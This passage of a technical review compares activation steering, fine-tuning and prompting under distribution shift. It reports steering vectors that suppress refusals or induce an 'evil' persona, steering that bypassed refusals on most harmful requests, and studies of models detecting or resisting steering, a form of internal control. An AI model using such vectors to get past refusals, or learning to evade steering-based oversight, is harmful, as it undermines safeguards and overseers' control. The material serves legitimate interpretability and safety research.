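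They next discarded the LoRA and trained one vector from scratch. The vector did as well as LoRA or better on the city and function tasks, and on another in which the model learned to prefer risky or safe options. For cities and functions, though, the change was partly conditional, because they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name and so had to specify where it applied.

The proposed explanation is that the model already represents Tokyo, or caution, and that training finds a vector pointing towards that representation. The model can then apply everything it has learned about Tokyo to "City 12345". Some direct evidence supports this. When the model had learned to choose safe options, the direction taken from its LoRA was close to the directions for "cautious", "lowering" and similar words in several languages.

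Other evidence fits less well with the idea that a trained vector stands for an existing concept. The obvious vector for a code name is the average activation on the real name minus the average activation on the code. That vector also worked in early layers, but the trained vectors were very different from it, and often from one another when the researchers repeated the training. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four tasks, each at a different strength. It is hard to see how such a vector could stand for one existing concept. A trained vector may work because it triggers some combination of effects in later layers, and the operator can't tell which from its success alone.

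### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

A much more widely discussed case followed in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by editing its weights without gradient descent. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the small model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues took this as a sign that language models will soon optimize neural networks by reasoning about the weights directly.

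*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that the small model's main problem was repeating itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, which it did on 93% of the questions. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with one version that made progress and one that looped. As in contrastive activation addition, it subtracted the average activation on the productive texts from the average on the looping ones, but it averaged over all their tokens. It then rescaled the difference to length 1.

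Next, Astra wrote this direction, u, into the weights. It chose 64 columns of W_d in each of two layers and changed each column w to

w − 6(u·w)u

A column that used to push the activation by 1 along u now pushes it by −5, away from looping. Since every changed column moves along the same u, the edit to each layer has the form ΔW_d = uvᵀ, where v holds one number per column. The layer's output therefore changes by

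(ΔW_d)m = (v·m)u

The left side is the leftover term from Adila and colleagues' analysis. The right side is a steering formula, with a fixed direction u and a strength v·m that depends on what the model is processing. The equation is exact within the edited block because Astra changed only W_d there.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that Astra had applied known steering techniques with a clever choice of data, and that "native weight editing" was the wrong description. They improved the edit by training the part that sets the strength while keeping u fixed. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a much better direction than the small model's real answers.

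They are right about the algebra, but the same algebra applies to any rank-one change to W_d, and a change of rank 8 is a sum of eight such terms. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, go further and interpret every neuron in a feed-forward block as a gated steering vector, because it adds its column of W_d in proportion to how active it is. On this view, a language model contains a very large number of steering vectors before anyone edits it. Astra's edit is informative because one direction was enough, provided it was the right one. In tests on training problems, pushing all the columns against u raised accuracy from about 9% to between 33% and 48%, while a random direction gave 12.5%.

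In the same model, even fixed vectors can reproduce a good part of fine-tuning's effect. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned only the weights with the largest gradients, at most 139,750 of them. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. The training concentrated on one channel in each of the first three layers. The values of these channels hardly change from token to token, so an edit confined to them amounts to adding a constant. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the accuracy of such an edit.

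None of this taught the small model mathematics. Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, but Astra could not meaningfully improve its mathematics. According to Barry, they concluded that an edit could remove an obstacle hiding an ability, but could not add an ability the model lacked.

Some useful weight changes are harder to reduce to a vector. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies the contrastive idea to weights instead of activations. It fine-tunes one copy of a model towards a behavior such as sycophancy and another against it, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. The paper reports that adding this difference to a model's weights often generalizes further than activation steering, presumably because the two fine-tuned copies capture something that the average activations do not.

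### Whether a prompt can produce the same activations

Steering can in principle copy a prompt, for much the same reason it can copy fine-tuning. An operator could record how an instruction changes each later token's activation at every layer, then add those changes when the instruction is absent. Prompt Steering Replacement is a simple approximation of this procedure.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt could have produced a given steered activation.

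The proof relies on counting the activations that prompts can produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. At a given layer, each token of each prompt produces one point in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Steering adds αv to an activation. The steered activation must land exactly on another of these points for a prompt to reproduce it.

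To show that a steered activation doesn't exactly match the activation from another prompt, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that around every point it equals its Taylor series. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set of measure zero, so it is enough to find one setting of the weights at which the distance isn't zero. If the weights start from ordinary random values, the probability of an exact match is then zero, and an earlier theorem implies that a finite amount of training doesn't change this.

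The result covers random vectors and vectors made by subtracting means, as in contrastive activation addition. An adversary could choose the steering vector v so that the steered activation matches another prompt's activation at one token, but the two sequences would almost surely differ at the next token.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that produces an "evil" persona. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they forced it to choose the nearest token each time, it mostly returned the original prompt, which led to the unsteered answer.

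### What the proof implies about outputs

The theorem is only about whether a steered activation exactly equals one that a prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues sometimes write as if they had also shown that a steered model can behave in ways that no prompt could bring about. But a steering vector a billionth as long would also move the activation to a place that no prompt reaches, and it would almost never change a word of the answer. Many different activations lead to the same next token, so a prompt can produce the same text as steering without producing the same activations.

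In their own experiments, they put up to 64 harmful requests with compliant answers before a new harmful request. With 32 or more of these examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, much as it did under steering. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as they added examples. The prompt and the vector had similar effects on refusal but worked differently inside the model. This also counts against proposals to treat in-context learning and steering as one mechanism.

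The proof also assumes continuous activations, but real models round their numbers. The paper's only evidence that rounded models behave the same way is an empirical check of one heavily rounded model. And the proof doesn't rule out a prompt whose activations come very close to the steered ones, which would be just as good for most purposes.

Testing a model with prompts can miss behavior that steering produces. In one model trained to resist attacks on its internal activations, forcing the answer to begin with "Here" never got past its refusals, while steering did so on 91% of harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which is a crude method, but it is unlikely to explain a difference that large. If the support company tests its assistant with thousands of prompts and then turns on a steering vector, the assistant will run in internal states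 that none of those tests produced.

### Which shifts steering could handle

A common summary is that steering brings out abilities a model already has but doesn't add knowledge. This summary holds up well for new desired behavior such as the uncertainty policy, which only requires the assistant to do more of what it can already do. If a fixed vector is too blunt, varying its strength with the input still counts as steering.

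Whether steering can replace fine-tuning on new inputs depends on why the model does badly. If the assistant understands Telugu but tends to drift into English halfway through an answer, a vector might remove that obstacle, which is rather like the loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B. If the model's Telugu is poor, adding a constant vector is unlikely to supply the missing vocabulary and grammar. The failed edit of Gemma 3 270M suggests the same, although it was one attempt by one editor on one very small model.

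The summary is least accurate for facts. Before training, Gemma 3 12B had no information about which city was "City 12345", and a single vector supplied the link. The model already had the other information about the city, so the vector only had to connect a new name to it. A new refund period is arguably the same sort of fact, since the model has representations of refunds and of 45 days. The company could try to train a vector for it and add it wherever the refund period comes up, but this would require training examples, a rule for where to add the vector, and probably another vector for each new fact. Adding a sentence to the prompt is far easier. The prompt can also hold a whole table of delivery charges, and the attention blocks can pick out the relevant line, which a fixed vector has no obvious way to do.

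For skills, the kind of steering matters more than the choice between steering and fine-tuning. Interventions that depend on the input came close to full fine-tuning on mathematics and ListOps, while fixed vectors sometimes fell well behind. Even the large gains don't prove that steering created a skill, because fine-tuning may also have relied on what the model had already learned. The reasoning model that went from 10.2% to 84.7% had already been trained on a much stronger model's answers, so it probably knew a good deal of grade-school mathematics before it was steered.

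## Why a fixed steering vector can fail on new inputs

A fixed steering vector adds the same shift to every activation, but that shift often has different effects on different inputs, sometimes even on questions like those used to compute the vector.

### Effects that vary or reverse between inputs

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual questions instead. They made contrastive vectors for 40 behaviors, most of them from model-written test questions with two possible answers, and tried them on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question they took the model's score for the answer that shows the behavior, minus its score for the other answer, at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line:

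score gap ≈ s·α + constant

The slope s is the question's steerability. If s = 2, raising α from 0 to 1 widens the gap by 2. If s is negative, the vector pushes the model away from the intended behavior.

Steerability varied widely between questions for every behavior, and the range always included negative values. For several behaviors, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this. If the support company's uncertainty vector had a slope of 3 on half of its questions and −1 on the other half, the average slope would be 1. That would look like a modest success, even though the assistant became more confident on half of its answers.

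Some behaviors hardly responded to steering. These were largely the same in both models (rank correlation 0.77), so Tan and colleagues concluded that success depends more on the behavior and its dataset than on the model.

All of this happened without any distribution shift. They then tested the same vectors on prompts with an added instruction to show more or less of the behavior. Behaviors that had been easy to steer usually remained so, with a rank correlation between the original and changed prompts of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the vectors worked somewhat less well on average, and failed for a few behaviors. They transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly on both sets of prompts. This relationship was weak, but it is awkward for operators, who mostly steer to make a model do something it doesn't normally do.

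### Quirks of the training examples

The support company varied whether the hedged answer was (A) or (B), so that its vector would not encode a letter. Tan and colleagues did the same, and also balanced "Yes" and "No", but they still found that some behaviors were much easier to steer when the desired answer was (B), and others when it was (A). They call this steerability bias. Balancing the examples keeps the letter out of the average difference, but the model can still respond more strongly to the vector under one letter than the other. These biases explained much of the variation in steerability between questions for some behaviors, but left most of it unexplained for others.

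Letters and yes-or-no answers are easy to check, but there may be other quirks that nobody has thought to look for. If the hedged option was nearly always the longer one, the company's vector might partly encode a preference for longer options. That would raise its test score but do little for a customer who asks an open question.

A steering vector can also fail for reasons other than poor training examples. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes steering models to acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a cue in the question. The size of the effect depended mainly on where the vector was applied, not on where it came from. Some vectors had no effect in the setting that produced them but worked in another. A company therefore can't tell from a vector's success or failure in one language whether it will work in another.

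### Measurements that predict reliability

Braun (2025) followed up these findings in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, by studying what distinguishes the behaviors that steer reliably. The thesis was finished in June 2025 and released more widely in February 2026. It covers 36 two-option datasets of the same kind on Llama-2-7B-Chat and identifies two useful properties of the activations used to build a vector.

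The first is directional agreement, meaning how closely the differences from individual pairs point the same way as their average. Take two behaviors with two pairs each:

| | Difference, pair 1 | Difference, pair 2 | Average (the vector) | Cosine with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior X | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 0.89 |
| Behavior Y | (2, 6) | (2, −6) | (2, 0) | 0.32 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Both behaviors produce the same vector, but for Y that vector omits most of the difference between the two answers in either pair. Braun found that higher agreement between directions predicted more reliable steering.

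The other property is separability. The operator projects every training activation onto the line through the two averages and checks how far the groups overlap. One measure is the discriminability index:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / σ

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two groups' average positions on the line, and σ is the typical spread within a group. If hedged answers average 4 and confident ones average 2, a spread of 0.5 gives d′ = 4, and the groups are clearly separate. With a spread of 4, d′ drops to 0.5 and the groups mostly overlap. Behaviors with better separation were more reliably steerable. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation track steerability across several model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

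These checks are easy to run because the company has already saved the activations. If the results are poor, rewriting the prompts will probably not help much. Braun compared seven types of training prompt and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall. Behaviors that could be steered well with one type also tended to steer well with the others.

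The measurements describe only the training examples, though, not later inputs. The company could translate some of its pairs into Telugu and check whether the differences within the translated pairs still align with the English vector. This seems a natural extension, but Braun validated the measure for a different use.

The thesis concludes that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behavior. This could happen if ordinary activations lie on a curved surface. On a circle, the direction that follows the curve at the top leads straight off it at the side. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along a fitted surface, because a straight push can pass through regions that natural activations don't occupy. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*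 (2026) offers a rival explanation that keeps straight concept directions but drops the usual assumption that they are perpendicular to each other, so the effects of a push along one depend on the input. Under either explanation, a vector that works on average can still fail on a given customer's question.

### Too weak for one input and too strong for another

Even when a steering vector has a good direction, the right strength can change with the input. Adding (1, 0) to an activation of (0, 1) turns it by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer, but adding it to (0, 5) turns that activation by only 11 degrees and makes it 2% longer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates the change in direction from the change in length. In its experiments, an activation's direction carried most of the information about a concept, but modest changes in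 length could still harm fluency and general ability.

Scaling the steering vector to the length of each activation removes this problem, but it doesn't help when inputs need different amounts of steering. For example, the assistant might already have been going to hedge on one question but not on another.

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much the right steering strength varies. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using two kinds of vector and up to 45 strengths. A judge model labelled each of the 1.42 million answers as under-steered if it lacked the concept, successful if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt, or over-steered if it no longer answered the prompt coherently.

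As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. Over all strengths it was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and type of vector. Those figures include many strengths that nobody would choose, so they don't measure how well a tuned vector works. The strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts, and so did the width of the working range. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the answers from under-steered to over-steered. Prompts made less difference than concepts, which is mildly encouraging for a company that wants one policy to hold over many questions. Features of the conversation, such as including an explicit warning, steered better than surface features such as emojis, and hedging is closer to the first kind.

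### FaithSteer-BENCH

A company that deploys a steering vector usually picks one strength and keeps it fixed. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this practice. It covers six models (three versions of Llama 2, two of Gemma, and Qwen2.5-7B) and four ways of making a vector: contrastive activation addition, a linear probe, and two methods based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation. The eight behaviors tested are hallucination, refusal, corrigibility, coordination with other AIs, preference for immediate reward, a disposition in a decision-theory puzzle, self-awareness and survival instinct.

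For each method and model, they chose a strength on separate calibration questions and then froze it. The main score is the average probability that the model gives to the target answer. A setting has to pass three gates:

1. **Control.** On ordinary questions, the score is at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's, accuracy rises by at least 0.05, and the gain varies little between questions (a variance of at most 0.02).
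2. **Utility.** Average accuracy on four general benchmarks falls by no more than two points.
3. **Robustness.** In the worst stress test, the score is still at least 80% of what it was on ordinary questions.

The stress tests keep the question but change its surroundings. One adds a system prompt presenting the question as part of an official evaluation of steering. Another imposes a rule, such as always siding with humans. Others relabel the options from letters to numbers, translate the question into Chinese, or encode it in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. A further test rebuilds the vector from 5% to 15% of the examples. These are the scores for contrastive steering on the hallucination questions:

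| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, ordinary questions | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Steering, ordinary questions | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Steering, role change | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Steering, imposed rule | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Steering, numbered options | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Steering, Base64 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

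On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the steered score fell from 0.78 to 0.67 when the role changed, which looks like a clear case of steering weakening. The size of the weakening is uncertain because the benchmark's tables give no unsteered score for the changed role. If that score stayed at 0.59, the gain from steering fell from 0.19 to 0.08, a loss of more than half. The result would still pass the robustness gate, which compares total scores rather than gains, because 0.67 is 86% of 0.78.

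The 0.78 is also open to doubt, because the tables print identical results on ordinary questions for hallucination and corrigibility on this model, for every method and for no steering. This is probably a copying error. If the figures belong to corrigibility, that would also explain why one of the PCA vectors seems to improve from 0.36 to 0.68 under the role change. The Gemma-7B results don't have this duplication, and that model's score fell less, from 0.80 to 0.75.

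Role changes could also help. On the refusal questions, the score for contrastive steering on Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Encoding the questions in Base64 brought every model in the table to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that steering is brittle when the format changes, but a simpler explanation is that models of this size couldn't decode the questions.

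The published gate results are complete only for refusal, where they cover contrastive and probe vectors on four models. None of the eight settings passed the control gate, although some came close. All four contrastive settings passed the utility gate, and all four probe settings failed it. Only contrastive steering on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate. Its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of the original, but a score of 0.48 is no better than guessing, so it would be wrong to call this setting robust.

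In one of the paper's diagnostics, using a probe vector on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the changes in activations became more alike across questions under Base64, with an average cosine of 0.91 instead of 0.60, but the refusal score fell to about 0.5. An operator who checked only whether the vector was changing the activations would not have noticed the problem.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the tests are multiple-choice, whereas customers type open questions and get paragraphs back. The accuracies mostly move in steps of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions per behavior, so differences of a few points may be noise. The benchmark gives good reason to expect uneven results from a fixed steering strength, but the company can't use it to predict how much of its own vector's effect will remain on new inputs.

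### Adapting the strength to the input

If one strength can't suit every input, a gate like the one Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train can adjust the strength for each input. Their gate needs a control set of examples in addition to the usual source and target sets. For the support company, the source set would contain overconfident answers, the target set would contain properly hedged ones, and the control set would contain answers that should stay as they are, such as the company's phone number.

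With activations of 4,096 entries, the gate adds about 8,200 arithmetic operations per token at each layer, a tiny fraction of the layer's own computation. The operator also has to collect the control set and check that the classifier at each layer works. If a classifier fails to separate source from control, it outputs values around 0.5, and the gate applies about half of the push to everything. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest that cautious operators skip such layers.

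Several methods adjust the steering to each input. Conditional activation steering (CAST) steers only if the input's activations are similar enough to a stored pattern, so the operator has to choose a threshold. MERA sets the strength according to how far an activation lies from a classifier's boundary. AlphaSteer learns a matrix meant to avoid steering harmless inputs, but the matrix has millions of entries, which makes overfitting likely when examples are scarce. *MetaSteer* (2026) trains an adapter that can change both the direction and the strength of the steering, depending on the instruction.

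All of these add a component that was trained on past inputs and can itself fail on new ones. A gate trained on English answers may not detect an overconfident answer in Telugu, in which case the steering stays off. The company then has to test both the gate and the vector in each new language.

### Limiting how far outputs move

Another approach is to search for a vector that achieves the goal while changing the model's output probabilities as little as possible. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, do this separately for each prompt. They add a vector u_t just before the model computes its scores for token t, and adjust these vectors to maximize

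average reward − (λ/2) · Σ u_tᵀ F_t u_t

A separate reward model or a set of tests provides the reward, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The matrix F_t measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to a push in each direction. In effect, the penalty is the variance of the changes in the token scores, weighted by how likely each token was. If a push raises every score by 3, the penalty is zero because softmax gives the same probabilities as before, but the penalty can be large if a push of the same length raises one likely token's score and lowers another's.

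On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the KL divergence, a measure of how much the output probabilities changed, from 162 to 47.5, while the reward rose slightly, from 9.31 to 9.60. Penalizing the length of the vectors instead almost eliminated the change but reduced the reward to 8.39, below the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 ordinary answers. The method had the best average reward, or tied for it, in six of seven combinations of model and task. In the preference tests, the same reward model both guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting flaws in that model.

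The method needs a reward model and 256 to 1,024 sampled answers for every prompt, which is far too much for live customer support. The company could use the same penalty when it trains a vector in advance. But the penalty only guards against over-steering, so a vector that had no effect on Telugu answers would incur no penalty.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues try to detect a bad steering strength before the model finishes its answer. They let the steered model write up to six tokens, then run the unsteered model over the same text and compare the activations. Since the text is identical, any difference comes from the steering. A set of decision trees uses these differences to predict whether the full answer will be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

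Macro-F1 measures the predictor's accuracy by averaging F1 equally over the three groups. F1 combines the share of a group that the predictor finds with the share of its predictions for that group that are right. Macro-F1 for difference-of-means vectors was about 0.8 on concepts from the training data and about 0.72 on new ones. For probe vectors, it was 0.65 to 0.69 on new concepts. The predictor was best at detecting over-steering, where it found 87% to 93% of cases. It misclassified 20% to 37% of successful answers as under-steered, so an operator who always followed it would often steer harder than necessary. More than three quarters of the useful information came from the first two tokens.

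When used to choose which strengths to try, the predictor found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search for each prompt, while generating about 11% as many tokens. That would have saved the company much of its trial and error over α. The predictor is less attractive as a live safeguard, because the system would have to write several short openings for every question, run the model a second time on each opening, and still have a judge check the finished answers. The operator also needs a large set of labelled, steered answers for training. The new concepts were tested on the same 50 prompts as the old ones, all from a standard English instruction dataset, so the company can infer little about unseen languages from the results on unseen concepts.

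### Whether more capable models will resist steering

These remedies all assume that the model does not resist steering, which some researchers expect to change as models improve. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct experimental evidence in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a mostly sensible answer, even though the vector was still active.

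Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered in this way less than 1% of the time, and no model restarted in any of the 7,892 unsteered answers. Contrastive vectors gave similar results. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it drifted off topic raised its rate of successful recovery to 14.8%, so a harmless-looking line in a system prompt could work against a steering vector.

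This evidence is limited. The 70-billion-parameter model still failed to recover openly about 96% of the time, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Most of the initial correction also seems to come from reading the off-topic text rather than detecting a change in the activations, because the unsteered model corrected itself more often when given an off-topic opening than the steered model did. The quality of the answers after that correction is harder to explain, since recent on-topic text accounted for only about half of it. Hedging also doesn't take an answer off topic, so the support company's vector would give the model much less to correct.

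Detecting steering and resisting it are also separate abilities. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts absent from training, with no false alarms on clean inputs. Before this training, no model detected more than 8.1%. But the trained models missed nearly all vectors that pointed in a very different direction from the contrastive vectors used in training.

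Training the models to detect steering didn't help them resist it. In a test that steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the wrong answer more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones still answered fluently but incorrectly. These results don't rule out a model that learns both to detect steering and to resist it.

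The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* goes well beyond these results and conjectures that, as models improve, the range of steering strengths that have a useful effect without causing incoherence will shrink to nothing. In a small test, its author tried to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more factual questions showed the same trend on the three smaller models.

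The test used very simple vectors and measured general ability with five short programming problems. The author suspects that the larger models store facts more redundantly, so a single vector is less likely to override them, and that they weren't deliberately resisting. This seems the better explanation, and it would make false facts unusually hard to steer towards. For other concepts, however, steering can have more effect on larger models. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), its average effect grew about 3.4-fold between the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of research models, although it levelled off after 2.8 billion.

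None of these experiments used a model close to the current frontier, since Llama-3.3-70B came out in December 2024. Growing resistance is so far a plausible conjecture with a little evidence for it. The company has to compute a new vector whenever it changes models, which is a good time to check whether any steering strength still makes the assistant hedge while remaining coherent.

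## Steering, fine-tuning and prompting tested on shifted inputs

Once the support assistant hedges properly in English, the company needs to know whether it will still do so in other languages, and whether a prompt, fine-tuning or a steering vector would preserve the behavior best. Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in SteerScope, their October 2026 benchmark. It covers 23 methods, including two forms of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on Gemma-2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They developed each change in English and tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

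### How SteerScope measures retention

The behaviors in SteerScope are 500 "concepts", each a short description of something that can appear in text, code or mathematics. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, and most of the methods learned from these. The changed Gemma model then answered general instructions, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points:

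- Concept expression (C): whether the concept appears in the answer.
- Instruction relevance (I): whether the answer addresses the instruction.
- Fluency (F): whether the language reads naturally.

The overall score for an answer is the harmonic mean of the three:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, O is also zero. An answer with full marks on all three gets an O of 2. If the answer drifts from the instruction and I drops to 1, O falls to 1.5. If it ignores the instruction completely, O is 0. A vector that makes the model talk only about the concept therefore scores badly.

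The gain from a method is its average O minus the unchanged model's average O in the same language. Retention is then

retention = (average gain in the four new languages) / (gain in English)

For example, if a vector raises O from 0.1 to 0.9 in English and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the other languages, the gains are 0.8 and 0.6, so retention is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Subtracting the unchanged model's score avoids penalizing a method for the model's weaker starting performance in Korean. Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method from the English results and kept it for every language, much as an operator who hadn't planned for the shift would.

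### What survived the change of language

These are the results for seven of the methods. A-PSR is the version of Prompt Steering Replacement that acts at every layer.

| Method | Gain in English, 2B model | Gain in new languages, 2B model | Retention, 2B model | Retention, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
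| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Steering methods differ from one another more than steering as a whole differs from fine-tuning. A-PSR held up as well as LoRA and better than full fine-tuning. In the new languages, it also gained more than prompting on both models, with 0.87 versus 0.85 on the smaller and 1.13 versus 0.98 on the larger. Difference of means, the kind of vector the support company would probably try first, lost more than half of an already small gain on the 2-billion-parameter model.

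A weak method can also have high retention. The highest retention in the benchmark is 1.23, for a linear probe on the larger model. The probe's gain rose from 0.21 in English to 0.26 in the other languages, about a quarter of the gain from prompting in those languages.

The separate scores for concept expression, relevance and fluency show what went wrong. On the smaller model, difference of means raised concept expression by 0.31 in both English and the new languages, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods with a substantial English gain on that model, 11 lost more relevance in the new languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. One plausible reason is that a steering strength tuned on English is too high for other languages. A company that checked its Spanish answers only for hedging could conclude that the vector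 worked, while customers were getting clumsy answers that missed the question.

On the smaller model, FLAS's gain in concept expression fell from 1.06 to 0.47. Full fine-tuning kept more of its gain, which fell from 1.17 to 0.88, but its losses of relevance and fluency hardly changed.

### Prompting and the balance of side effects

Retention covers only three scores, so to assess a change's wider effects on the model, Yang and colleagues averaged the damage over eleven measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks, relevance and fluency. At its chosen strength on the larger model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 out of a possible 2, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range.

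No steering method, at any strength tested, expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also doing more damage. This result could have depended on weighting all eleven measures equally, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8% of the draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger, no other method beat the prompt on both counts. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, the figures dropped to 89% and 92%. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a steering method that beats the prompt.

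This result is strong evidence for trying a prompt first. It is weaker evidence about distribution shift, because most of the eleven measures come from English tests that Yang and colleagues did not repeat in the new languages. Some steering methods could strengthen a concept more than the prompt did, though with drawbacks.

### How far SteerScope's results carry over

SteerScope's concepts are quite unlike the company's uncertainty policy. The model that wrote the prompts had to make Gemma mention the concept even where it seemed out of place, and the training answers followed a similar rule, so the task itself causes some loss of relevance. Doubt about a refund deadline is relevant to a question about refunds, so the company's vector might reduce relevance less.

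The comparison with fine-tuning is also less solid than it looks in the table. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues tested full fine-tuning across languages on only 13 concepts for the smaller model and 15 for the larger, compared with 50 for the other methods. A few awkward concepts could therefore account for much of full fine-tuning's low retention. Their LoRA was also small (rank 4, applied to one attention matrix in each of four layers), and a support company would probably train a larger one.

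Difference of means improved from 0.46 on the smaller model to 0.88 on the larger one, but model size may explain little of this gain. Both models received the vector at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger. The smaller model might have done better with an earlier layer.

SteerScope also tests methods with little data, which matters because a new requirement seldom comes with many examples. With 24 labelled answers per concept instead of 144, A-PSR still gained 0.91 in English on the larger model, while difference of means gained 0.21 and LoRA gained 0.09. LoRA gained 0.39 on the smaller model, so its training settings may have suited the larger model badly when data was short. However, A-PSR learns by imitating a prompt, so an operator who can use it already has a prompt that works, and that prompt gained 1.06 in the same test.

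The benchmark tests only shifts in language, and all four new languages are widely used. It does not include Telugu or Bengali. Two other studies leave open how prompting, fine-tuning and steering rank under shifts in time, customers or format, such as a change in customers' questions over a year. Seegmiller and Preum tested later periods and other places, but looked only at trained models. Ding and colleagues' stress tests compared steering methods only with one another and with no steering.

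### Logical reasoning in ten languages

Telugu and Bengali do appear in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, February 2026), and there the ranking is very different. The study tested whether models could tell if short arguments were valid. Models tend to judge this by whether the conclusion is true. If everything with fins lives in the desert and dolphins have fins, it follows that dolphins live in the desert, but many models call the argument invalid because dolphins don't live there.

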